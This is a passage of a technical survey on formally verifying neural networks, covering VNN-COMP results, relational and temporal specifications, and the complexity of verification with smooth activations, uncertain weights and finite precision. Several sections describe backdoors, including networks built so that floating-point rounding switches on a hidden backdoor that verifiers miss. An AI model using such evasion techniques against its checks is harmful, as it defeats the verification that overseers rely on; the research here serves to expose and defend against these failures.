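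Extra layers can also express constraints that the query format lacks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes two benchmarks that do this. In one, the output of a network that taxis an aircraft must stay close to a linear function of its input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the benchmark's creators added a connection that copies the input to the output layer. In the other, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and extra layers calculate how much the prediction violates the physical constraints.

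The disadvantage is that the verifier has to support every function in the added layers. The layers added in the power grid benchmark contain sines, cosines and squares. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of that benchmark's 69 tasks, but PyRAT, which came third in the competition, solved only 40.

### Joining copies of a network

To check a relational property, a verifier needs several copies of the network. Boetius and Leue (2023) give a general method for this in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. A small "input network" generates the inputs to compare, each copy of the original network processes one of them, and a small "output network" combines the results into a single number. The property holds if and only if this number is never negative. Boetius and Leue construct both small networks by hand instead of training them, so the networks represent the property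 exactly.

For a network that estimates house prices, the input network can take two floor areas a and b and one age. It produces the two houses

(min(a, b), age) and (max(a, b), age)

and the output network subtracts the first estimate from the second. If the result is never negative, the estimate never falls as floor area increases. The verifier only needs to handle a range for each input and check the sign of one output, which almost any verifier can do.

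Taken literally, Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity is too strict because it allows the two inputs to differ in entries other than the one being compared. Two houses with the same area but different ages would each have to be worth at least as much as the other, so the network would have to ignore age. Requiring both houses to have the same age fixes this.

They cover five global properties, which apply to all inputs and not just those near a known example:

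| Property | Inputs to compare | Number that must not be negative |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Two inputs, one larger in a chosen entry | The change in the output, in the required direction |
| Global robustness of scores | An input and a slightly changed version | ε minus the largest change in any score |
| Global robustness with an extra label | An input and a slightly changed version | Nonnegative if the labels match or either is "not robust here" |
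| Lipschitz continuity | Any two inputs | K × (distance between inputs) − (distance between outputs) |
| Dependency fairness | One input for each value of a sensitive attribute | Nonnegative if all inputs can share a label |

One of the two kinds of global robustness limits how much the scores can change between similar inputs, and the other lets the network mark inputs near a boundary between labels. Both avoid requiring every pair of similar inputs to get the same label. Under that requirement, the whole input space would have to share one label, because a long chain of small changes could connect any input to any other.

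Boetius and Leue consider dependency fairness too simple a criterion. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, which is not enough to make real decisions fair.

The paper has no experiments, so it does not show how large a network the recipe can handle or how long verification takes. It suggests α,β-CROWN as a promising tool for the recipe, since that verifier already accepts networks with arbitrary connections. It also says that some properties will probably still need specialised methods.

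VNN-COMP 2026 provides some evidence that joint queries are practical for small networks. Four of its benchmarks existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows a query to declare several networks. Two of these use networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The networks have 300 ReLU units each. Judging by the benchmarks' names, one is about monotonicity and the other compares networks with the same structure. Each benchmark had 50 tasks, and the table gives the number that each tool solved:

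| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | – |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 38 | 40 | 32 | – | – |
| Non-linear adaptive cruise control | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | 19 | 39 |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

So at least these six tools can read some VNN-LIB 2.0 queries. A seventh, Agate, accepts the format, but its parser did not yet support strict inequalities. SobolBox reads only version 1.0.

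All 50 monotonicity properties were false, so that benchmark tests only whether tools can find a pair of inputs that breaks monotonicity, not whether they can prove that no such pair exists. The comparison of networks is stronger evidence, because α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its properties and found counterexamples to the other four.

### Vehicle

Writing queries by hand is slow and leads to mistakes. Vehicle, the language that Daggitt and colleagues developed, lets users write the original property and leave the rewriting to a compiler. The house price property could look like this:

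```
@network
price : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
monotone : Bool
monotone = forall a b age .
  0 <= a <= 500 and a <= b <= 500 and 0 <= age <= 100 =>
  price [a, age] ! 0 <= price [b, age] ! 0
```

The first declaration gives the network's type, a function from two numbers to one. If the user passes it three numbers, the compiler reports an error before verification starts. Users can define their own functions, apply a condition to every entry of an image, and refer to a dataset whose file they supply when running the compiler.

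Vehicle's compiler negates the property, replaces each call to the network with variables for its inputs and outputs, and splits the result into queries without "or". It also saves a plan for combining the answers. If a query has a solution, Vehicle translates the solution back into a counterexample for the original property, such as two floor areas and an age. A short specification can produce many queries. Checking local robustness around 10,000 images of digits takes 90,000 queries, because each image has nine wrong labels.

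The current documentation, Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, describes two kinds of property that the tool can't verify. One is any property that uses a quantified variable in a nonlinear way. A condition such as x · x > 2 or x · y > 2 is not allowed, even if it restricts only the inputs. The other is any property with alternating quantifiers, such as surjectivity:

forall y . exists x . f x == y

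Replacing "exists" with "not" and "forall" makes no difference, because the compiler analyzes the property's logical meaning. But it accepts "(forall x . …) and (exists y . …)", because it can check the two parts separately. When it rejects a property, it reports which product or quantifier caused the problem.

Vehicle's formulas are therefore close to the part of NNL in which each quantified statement uses only one kind of quantifier. Vehicle's language can express surjectivity, and Bollig's decision procedure for NNL could decide it, so the limit comes from the verifiers Vehicle depends on. Its "verify" command currently calls only Marabou, although the compiler can also write VNN-LIB queries for other tools. Cordeiro and colleagues note that CAISAR, the other main prototype of a high-level specification language, connects to far more verifiers and can combine several of them.

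### Properties of the form "there exists … for all"

A user can still settle some properties with alternating quantifiers by running several ordinary queries. The simplest approach is to guess what should exist and use a verifier to check the rest, as in the proof that the maximum network is surjective.

Engineers already prove that controlled systems are stable by finding a function of the system's state that meets certain conditions throughout a region. One VNN-COMP benchmark applies this method to a simulated drone. The controller and the function are both trained neural networks, and the verifier only has to check that the conditions hold for every state in the region. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, and that the conditions held in 68 and failed in 12. A failed check rules out only the function that was tested, and another function might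 still prove the system stable.

For backdoors, a loop can use each failed guess to improve the next one. It keeps a list of images and alternates between two queries:

1. Find a trigger that works on every image in the list.
2. Check whether this trigger works on all allowed images. If it fails on one, add that image to the list and return to step 1.

If a trigger passes the second step, the network has a backdoor trigger. If the first step finds no trigger, none exists, because a trigger that works on all images would also work on the few in the list. Researchers in program synthesis use the same kind of loop to write programs that must work for every input.

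The two-pixel network from the proof about backdoors shows how this can save work. The list might begin with the image whose other pixel is white. A white trigger works on that image, but the second query finds that it fails when the other pixel is black, so we add the image with the black pixel to the list. No black or white trigger works on both images, which proves that the network has no backdoor.

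Each round rules out at least one trigger, so the loop always stops if there are finitely many triggers, but in the worst case it has to go through nearly all of them. If pixel values are real numbers, it may run forever, producing slightly different triggers that all fail. The method is therefore useful for some networks, but it is not a decision procedure for these properties.

### Results of VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

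The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer teams wanted to include. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tasks, or 95%. In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

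The table gives some of the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | What the property requires | Network parameters | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | An aircraft gets suitable advice for avoiding a collision | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| NN4Sys | Prediction errors stay small, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 |
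| TinyImageNet | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| ViT | Same, for vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| VGG-16 | Same, for a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

ACAS Xu is the oldest of these benchmarks and shows how much the tools have improved. When researchers first published its properties, verifying them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes per task.

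The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logical formulas as networks, much as the proof that reachability is NP-hard does. Its formulas have up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 tasks, so such encodings aren't always hard at this size.

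α,β-CROWN's overall score of 94% covers only the competition's benchmarks, which don't represent all the properties engineers might want to check. Almost a third of the regular tasks come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. Without those tasks, the score falls to 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also adapt them to what verifiers can do. The transformer benchmark, for instance, uses networks with only two or three layers, and an object detection benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. All the properties can be written as quantifier-free VNN-LIB queries, so the competition didn't test alternating quantifiers.

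Some of the answers may also be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so they accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proving 190 of 200 robustness properties on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of them, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. The main scoring gave NNV full credit anyway, while an alternative scoring with a small tolerance for rounding errors penalised it 19 times. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the disagreement.

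A similar doubt applies to the 2026 results on the vision transformer benchmark. A tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as true, although it had solved only 49 of the 200 tasks on CIFAR-100. The benchmark excludes images for which its creators found counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers.

### Machine-checked proofs

The languages of interactive theorem provers such as Agda can express quantifiers in any order, products of unknowns and claims about unlimited time. But these languages have no decision procedure, so a person or another program has to find each proof.

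Daggitt and colleagues combine the two approaches to prove that their car never leaves the road. The road extends 3 units to each side of its centre line. At each time step, the crosswind can change by up to 1, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25. The theorem covers any number of steps, so no single query to a verifier can express it.

The proof depends on the inequality for N above. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the car's previous, current and next positions. If the wind stayed the same and the controller did nothing, the car would move as far as it did in the last step. With a wind change g and sensor readings s₀ and s₁, its next position is therefore

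p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + g + N(s₁, s₀)

By the inequality, N(s₁, s₀) equals s₀ − 2s₁ + e for some e smaller than 1.25 in size. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so s₀ = p₀ + r₀ and s₁ = p₁ + r₁. Substituting these makes all the positions cancel:

p₂ = g + r₀ − 2r₁ + e

The size of the right-hand side is less than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The readings also stay within 3.25, so the inequality applies again at the next step.

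Agda checks this argument, and Marabou checks the inequality. Vehicle gives Agda Marabou's result and a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network. Because Agda never loads the weights, Daggitt and colleagues could use a network with more than 20,000 units, whereas earlier work that represented networks inside a theorem prover had managed only 10 or 20. They acknowledge that the driving problem is easy and that a much smaller network would have been enough.

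Agda trusts Marabou's answer without checking it, which is the weak point because verifiers have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample. Some researchers are therefore developing verifiers that also produce a proof for a separate program to check. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require such proofs eventually.

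These proofs probably can't always be short. Checking whether a "for all" property holds is co-NP-complete, so if every true one had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This limit applies to proofs by people, verifiers and AI systems. An AI system that is good at formal proofs could write the argument about the car's position, but it would probably do better to call a verifier for the inequality, which depends on the individual weights of more than 20,000 units.

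## Smooth activations, uncertain weights and machine arithmetic

NNL is decidable because a ReLU network with fixed weights and exact real arithmetic produces only linear constraints. Many networks and properties don't meet these conditions. A specification may multiply two unknowns, the units may compute smooth functions, the weights may be uncertain, and computers round their results. The quantifiers and connectives can stay the same in all four cases, but the arithmetic determines whether an algorithm exists and how long it takes.

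### Polynomial constraints

Suppose a network sets the voltage V and the current I of a heater, and the power must never exceed 100 watts:

∀x, V, I (N(x) = (V, I) → V·I ≤ 100)

NNL cannot express this, because it has no products of variables. Adding them turns linear real arithmetic into full real arithmetic, which Tarski proved decidable in a work published in 1951. Full real arithmetic also allows quantifier elimination. For example,

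∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0

The translation of ReLU networks into arithmetic works as before, so every first-order property with polynomial constraints remains decidable.

The units may also be nonlinear, as long as polynomials can describe them. For example, the output of the smooth, S-shaped function z/√(1 + z²) is the number y that has the same sign as z and satisfies y²(1 + z²) = z². A network of such units is therefore decidable too, so smoothness alone does not make a network undecidable.

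The obstacle is running time. With linear constraints, an activation pattern is a short certificate, because linear programming can solve the system that remains once the pattern is fixed. With polynomial constraints, fixing the pattern still leaves a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, so the search for a counterexample belongs to ∃ℝ instead of NP. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, point out that highly optimised solvers exist for NP-complete problems but that ∃ℝ has no comparable general-purpose tools. The known exact algorithms take time at least exponential in the number of variables, and translating a network adds a variable for every unit.

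### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's exponential function problem

Two common activation functions use the exponential function. The sigmoid,

σ(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1)

rises from 0 to 1, and tanh is a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. A formula can describe a sigmoid unit with input z and output y by the equation (e^z + 1)·y = e^z. Verifying such networks therefore reduces to deciding real arithmetic with the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can do this, a question known as his exponential function problem.

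*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reduction also works in the other direction. Its networks contain ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units and the rarer NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(z) + 1). If an algorithm could always decide whether such a network has an input and output that satisfy a given query, it would also solve Tarski's problem.

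The proof builds the missing operations out of activation functions, starting with the logarithm. A query can use a unit backwards, by fixing its output and asking for the input. For a number x between 0 and 1, the query asks for a, b and c with

σ(a) = x, tanh(b) = x and NLReLU(x) = c

Solving these equations gives

- a = ln x − ln(1 − x)
- 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- c = ln(1 + x)

In a − 2b + c, everything cancels except ln x. For x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. If x is at least 1, a single unit is enough, because NLReLU(x − 1) = ln x.

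The exponential function is the inverse of the logarithm, so y = e^x means the same as x = ln y. Logarithms also express multiplication of positive numbers, because c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. The formula treats negative numbers and zero as separate cases. Linear constraints and activation functions are therefore enough to express products and exponentials.

One gap remains because a query can use only "there exists", while Tarski's problem allows any sequence of quantifiers. Every formula with exponentials has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm for finding it, so they replaced the ordinary exponential with the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm can convert formulas that use this function, and that deciding arithmetic with it would also solve Tarski's problem.

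Extra blocks of quantifiers can make a property of a ReLU network harder to decide, but here they don't affect whether a decision procedure exists, because a procedure for queries with one block would yield one for every first-order sentence. The proof depends on NLReLU, but Isac and colleagues left open whether that function can be avoided. They also report that verification is known to be decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

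Tarski's problem still appears to be open in 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, a major open question in number theory, is true. The hard part is recognising when two expressions are equal. If two numbers differ, computing enough digits will show it, but matching digits, however many, never prove that the numbers are equal. Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected equalities between expressions with exponentials, such as e^e turning out to be a fraction. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a tool for machines controlled by sigmoid networks, notes that verifying these networks is decidable if the conjecture is true.

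A decision procedure would not necessarily be fast. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that even checking whether a sigmoid network is monotonic is at least as hard as any problem in ∀R, the class of complements of problems in ∃R. With some activation functions, no algorithm can decide every property the language can express. Real arithmetic with both exponentials and sines is undecidable because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, which lets the language express integer arithmetic.

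### Deciding up to a tolerance

A verifier can avoid Tarski's problem by accepting a small error. Suppose a counterexample is an input with N(x) ≥ 0. For a tolerance δ chosen by the user, the verifier returns one of two answers:

- No input gives N(x) ≥ 0, so the property holds.
- Some input gives N(x) ≥ −δ, so the property fails or comes close to failing.

Whichever answer the verifier returns is correct. If the largest output lies between −δ and 0, both are correct, and it may return either.

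When every input has a bounded range, such a procedure always stops. It can divide the input region into cells so small that the output hardly varies within each, then compute the output at the centre of every cell to sufficient accuracy. Either all the results are far enough below zero to prove the property, or the output at one of the centres is at least −δ. The procedure never has to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal. Ten inputs with 100 steps each would require 10^20 cells, so practical tools compute bounds over larger regions and split them only where necessary.

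*Verisig* gets a guarantee of this kind by translating a sigmoid network into a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change with sudden switches. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding the output range to within a tolerance is NP-complete for activations that limit how fast the output can change, including ReLU and sigmoid. They also prove that extra layers, like those DNNV adds, can reduce any quantifier-free linear property to a condition on a single output.

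An algorithm can also handle alternating quantifiers if all variables have bounded ranges and the functions are continuous. "For every y there is an x with f(x, y) ≥ 0" means that the minimum over y of the maximum over x of f(x, y) is at least zero, and an algorithm can compute that number to any required accuracy. To test whether a network can produce every output between −1 and 1, it would find the largest distance from any value in that range to the nearest output the network can produce. One algorithm can therefore check all these properties to within a tolerance, even for networks with sigmoid units.

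The verifier may fail to prove a property that holds with no margin. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) outputs exactly 1 for every x, so it satisfies the property that the output never exceeds 1. But it also comes within δ of violating that property for every δ, so the verifier can always return the second answer.

Monotonicity has this problem for every network. A counterexample is a pair x ≤ x′ with N(x) − N(x′) > 0. The relaxed condition is N(x) − N(x′) > −δ, which always holds when x = x′. The second answer is therefore always correct, and so uninformative. The user has to verify a weaker property instead, for instance that the output never falls by more than 0.01. If the network is monotone, a verifier with a tolerance of 0.001 must confirm this weaker property. Local robustness causes less trouble, because the correct label's score is often well above the others.

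### Uncertain weights

One of the nine test properties requires a network to stay safe when a hardware fault changes each stored weight by up to δ. This property produces polynomial constraints even for the simplest networks. In a chain of two units that pass on their input unchanged, an input x becomes w₁x after the first connection and w₂w₁x after the second. This is linear in x when the weights are known, but here the weights are also unknown, so it is a product of three unknowns. Each further layer adds another factor.

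*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers whether some weights within their tolerances and some allowed input lead to an unsafe output. It proves that this problem is ∃R-complete even when every unit computes the identity function, so that it outputs its weighted sum without applying ReLU. If the weights of such a network are fixed, the problem is in P.

A small example shows how weights can encode equations. Fix the network's input at 1, and let the weights a and b connect it to two units, whose values are then a and b. A third weight, q, appears on two connections. One starts at the input and produces q, and the other starts at the unit with value a and produces q·a. Now define the unsafe outputs by

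q = b, q·a = 1 and a = 2b

These are linear conditions on the four outputs, but together they imply 2b² = 1. If the tolerances allow a between 1.4 and 1.5, and b and q between 0.7 and 0.8, the only unsafe fault has a = √2 and b = q = 1/√2, and nobody could find it by trying decimal values.

The full proof uses only sums and pairs of numbers whose product is 1, as in this example. These are enough to express multiplication, because

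1/(1/x − 1/(x + 1)) = x² + x

gives squares, and 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y² gives products from squares. After some rescaling, the unsafe region can encode any system of polynomial equations. Better hardware doesn't remove the difficulty, since the problem remains ∃R-complete when the tolerances shrink as the network grows.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether all allowed weights and inputs lead to safe outputs is ∀R-complete, so the weight-fault property is in ∀R. It may be easier than the general problem because it gives every weight the same tolerance, while the completeness proof needs some weights to be exact. The proof also needs two connections to share a weight. This is normal in image networks, which apply the same weights to every part of an image. The complexity is open for networks that use each weight once and for faults that affect only a single weight.

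The result matters most for analog chips, whose weights vary continuously. In digital memory, a faulty weight can take only finitely many values. A list of the faulty weights together with an activation pattern is then a short certificate that the network is unsafe, so finding a fault is back in NP.

Complete verifiers that treat weights as constants cannot handle uncertain weights simply by adding variables. Unless NP equals ∃R, no polynomial-time translation can turn the problem into the mixed linear and integer constraints that many of these verifiers solve. A verifier can still compute bounds, since a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplied by an input between 0 and 2 gives a product between 0 and 2.2. But a verifier that relies only on such bounds may fail to reach an answer.

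Training also treats the weights as unknowns. Bertschinger and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples to within a given error. They proved the problem ∃R-complete for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs. With one output, it is only NP-complete. For some sets of whole-number examples, every perfect fit requires irrational weights. In practice, people train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and usually finds a good fit, but does not guarantee the best one. A verifier cannot rely on a search like this, because failing to find an unsafe fault does not prove that none exists.

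### The complexity of finite precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a network running on it has finitely many possible inputs. Two 32-bit inputs allow 2^64 combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, an algorithm could in principle try every input. Every first-order property of the network's inputs and outputs is therefore decidable, even if the network has sigmoid or sine units.

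*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) compares two kinds of specification for ReLU networks. Linear specifications are the usual constraints on inputs and outputs. Bit-vector specifications can refer to single bits, for example to require that an input and an output have the same sign bit. If the network's weights are already in the machine's number format, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for both kinds. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once.

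Verification can become more complex when the weights are exact fractions and the number format is given separately. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, but each number in that format has a million bits, so an input to the network can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. With linear specifications, the problem is still NP-complete. With bit-vector specifications, it is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. It is also PSPACE-complete for floating-point numbers, which store digits and an exponent separately, if the length of the exponent is constant.

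To show that polynomial memory is enough, Alsmann and colleagues use an automaton that reads all the numbers one bit at a time and stores mainly the carries, much like the automata for NNL. It has exponentially many states, but the algorithm computes each state when needed instead of storing them all. Adding two floating-point numbers requires shifting one until their digits line up, so when the exponents are long, the automaton may have to store exponentially many bits. For this case, they prove only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

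Henzinger and colleagues had earlier proved that verification with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. According to Alsmann and colleagues, some readers took this to mean that finite precision makes verification harder, when the cause was the richer specification language. For a network whose weights are already 32-bit numbers, the PSPACE result doesn't apply, and verification is in the same worst-case complexity class as over the reals. A verifier still has to account for every rounding step.

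### Verified networks that fail in floating point

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found errors caused by this assumption in the results of two verifiers. The 2025 and 2026 studies described next examined how much the running network can differ from the verified one.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. Computed from left to right, the sum

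2^24 + 1 − 2^24

equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0, because the format has no room for the added 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built units that compute such sums and used them as switches for backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One of their networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The weights and the test images were the same.

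Another of their networks reacts to the order of the additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. The table gives its accuracy in eight environments:

| Images at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With the same graphics processor and library, processing ten images at a time instead of one raised the accuracy from almost zero to 98%.

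Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. All of them detected the backdoor in the network from the table but missed the one that depends on precision and a third that only a few unusual orders of operations can trigger. The precision backdoor is the stronger evidence, since none of the eight environments triggered the third one. The verifiers' bounds were correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but the network that runs computes a different function.

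These networks were built to make verifiers give wrong answers, so they don't show how often ordinary networks fail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested both kinds. Its certifier computes an upper bound on how fast the network's scores can change with the input. It declares an image robust if, by this bound, no change within distance ε could remove the winning label's lead. The certifier's code is formally proved correct and computes with exact fractions, but it assumes that the network does too.

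For three normally trained image networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that violated the certificates, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no violation, so the rounding errors were too small to matter in practice.

Murray then added a million to the value of every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding partly erases the small differences that determine the label. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier declared 9,549 of 10,000 images robust. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image with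 a different label. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothes and 370 for one that classifies colour photographs, or 7.9% of the latter's certificates. The search can miss violations, so the true numbers may be higher.

An ordinary network may therefore be safe from this problem, but one from an untrusted supplier may not be, and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot tell them apart. Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores for any input within distance ε, and requiring the winning label's lead to cover that as well. The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had exposed and took only milliseconds per image. It certified noticeably fewer images only for the colour photographs. The method covers activation functions that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, but not sigmoid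 or tanh.

A neural network's implementation is a program, so general tools for verifying program code can check it and model its floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 problems. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 375 correct and 69 wrong in its best configuration. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in its basic configuration but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

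Such tools also need to know the order of the operations. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can specify 32-bit numbers, but this does not determine the order in which a graphics processor adds them. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound if the order is fixed and the verifier follows it exactly. If the order can vary from run to run, the verifier has to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results, which they suspect is NP-hard even for a single sum.

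## Properties over time and over inputs of any length

An image classifier runs once per photograph, so a specification only has to relate its input to its output. A controller runs repeatedly, as when a heating controller reads the state of a room, issues a command, and runs again once the room has changed. A controller's specification therefore describes whole runs of the system, as LTL does for a protocol. A sequence model, such as a recurrent network or a transformer, reads texts of any length and accepts or rejects each one, as a spam filter does. Its specification refers to positions in the text instead of points in time, and the simplest question is whether there is any text the model accepts.

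### Controllers over a fixed number of steps

Bollig gives a typical requirement for a controller: whenever a variable x reaches a critical threshold γ, it soon falls back below it. Without the word "soon", this is the LTL formula

G(x ≥ γ → F(x < γ))

It means the same as G F(x < γ), the form of the earlier heating requirement, because F also counts the present step.

A verifier for single queries can check such a requirement over a limited number of steps. Let s₀ be the initial state of the room, η the controller, and f a function that computes the next state from the current state and the command. Then

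s₁ = f(s₀, η(s₀)), s₂ = f(s₁, η(s₁)), and so on.

Writing out these equations for 20 steps "unrolls" the system into one large feed-forward network with 20 copies of the controller. If the controller has 300 ReLU units, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and f is linear, the query has 6,000 ReLU units. The upper limit on the number of activation patterns rises from 2^300 to 2^6000, which has 1,807 digits. The only input is still s₀, but having few inputs helps less than it does for a single run because every step adds more layers.

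Loose bounds also get worse from step to step. Suppose the next state is x − N(x), where

N(x) = ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x)

N(x) equals x/2 and the next state is x − N(x), so each step halves the state. A run that starts between −1 and 1 is within a millionth of 0 after 20 steps. A verifier that bounds each unit separately uses only the fact that N(x) lies between −½ and ½, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. This range grows by half at every step and reaches about −3,325 to 3,325 after 20 steps. Bounds that track how each unit depends on the input, like those of α,β-CROWN, reduce this problem.

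### Turning a temporal formula into a network

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits to the operators of LTL and allows conditions on real numbers. The formula

G[0,15] F[0,5] (T < 25)

requires that from each of the steps 0 to 15, the temperature T falls below 25 degrees within five steps. Evaluating it takes the temperatures up to step 20.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) translates such formulas into ReLU layers. It uses the formula's "robustness", a number that is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The condition T < 25 has the value 25 − T. An "and" takes the smaller of two values and an "or" takes the larger. G takes the minimum over its time interval, and F takes the maximum. If the temperatures at three steps are 26, 27 and 24.5, the condition has the values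 −1, −2 and 0.5, so F[0,2] (T < 25) has the value 0.5, which means the run satisfies the formula by half a degree.

Four ReLU units can compute a minimum:

min(x, y) = ½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

A maximum works similarly. The heating formula needs 16 maxima of six values each and one minimum of 16 values, for a total of 95 pairwise comparisons and 380 ReLU units. Adding these layers to the unrolled system gives a network that computes the robustness from the initial state. The verifier only has to check whether any allowed initial state gives a value of 0 or less.

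If the controller and the room are both ReLU networks or linear functions, the result is a decision procedure for every STL formula with a time limit and linear conditions. When no equations for the controlled system are available, Hashemi and colleagues suggest training a network to imitate it. The proof then covers only the imitation, and the real room may behave differently.

For other functions, they calculate how fast the robustness can change with the initial state and then sample initial states on a grid. Suppose changing the initial state by 1 changes the robustness by at most 4, and every allowed state is within 0.05 of a sample. If every sampled run has a robustness above 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, all allowed runs satisfy the formula. Like the earlier procedure for deciding properties up to a tolerance, this method needs many samples if there are many state variables, and it fails if the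 property holds with no margin.

Disturbances make the future branch, as in CTL. If somebody may open a window at any step, "on every path" remains easy to express, because the 20 possible disturbances become extra inputs of the same query. A bounded version of AG EF (T < 25) is harder, because it requires that, whatever has happened so far, some continuation brings the temperature below 25 degrees. This puts a "there exists" after a "for all". If the window is either open or closed at each step, a program could in principle check all 1,048,576 combinations for 20 steps. If the disturbances are real numbers, the property cannot be written as a single query.

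### Runs without an end

Checking 20 steps does not prove G F (T < 25), because the formula also covers every later step. In a finite system, every infinite run eventually repeats a state, so an LTL model checker only has to search for a path followed by a cycle. A room's temperature is a real number, so a run may never return to exactly the same state.

One solution is to find a region of states that the system never leaves. For the heating system, this might be all states with a temperature between 15 and 30 degrees. A verifier would then have to prove two statements about every state in the region:

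- The next state is also in the region.
- The temperature falls below 25 degrees within five steps.

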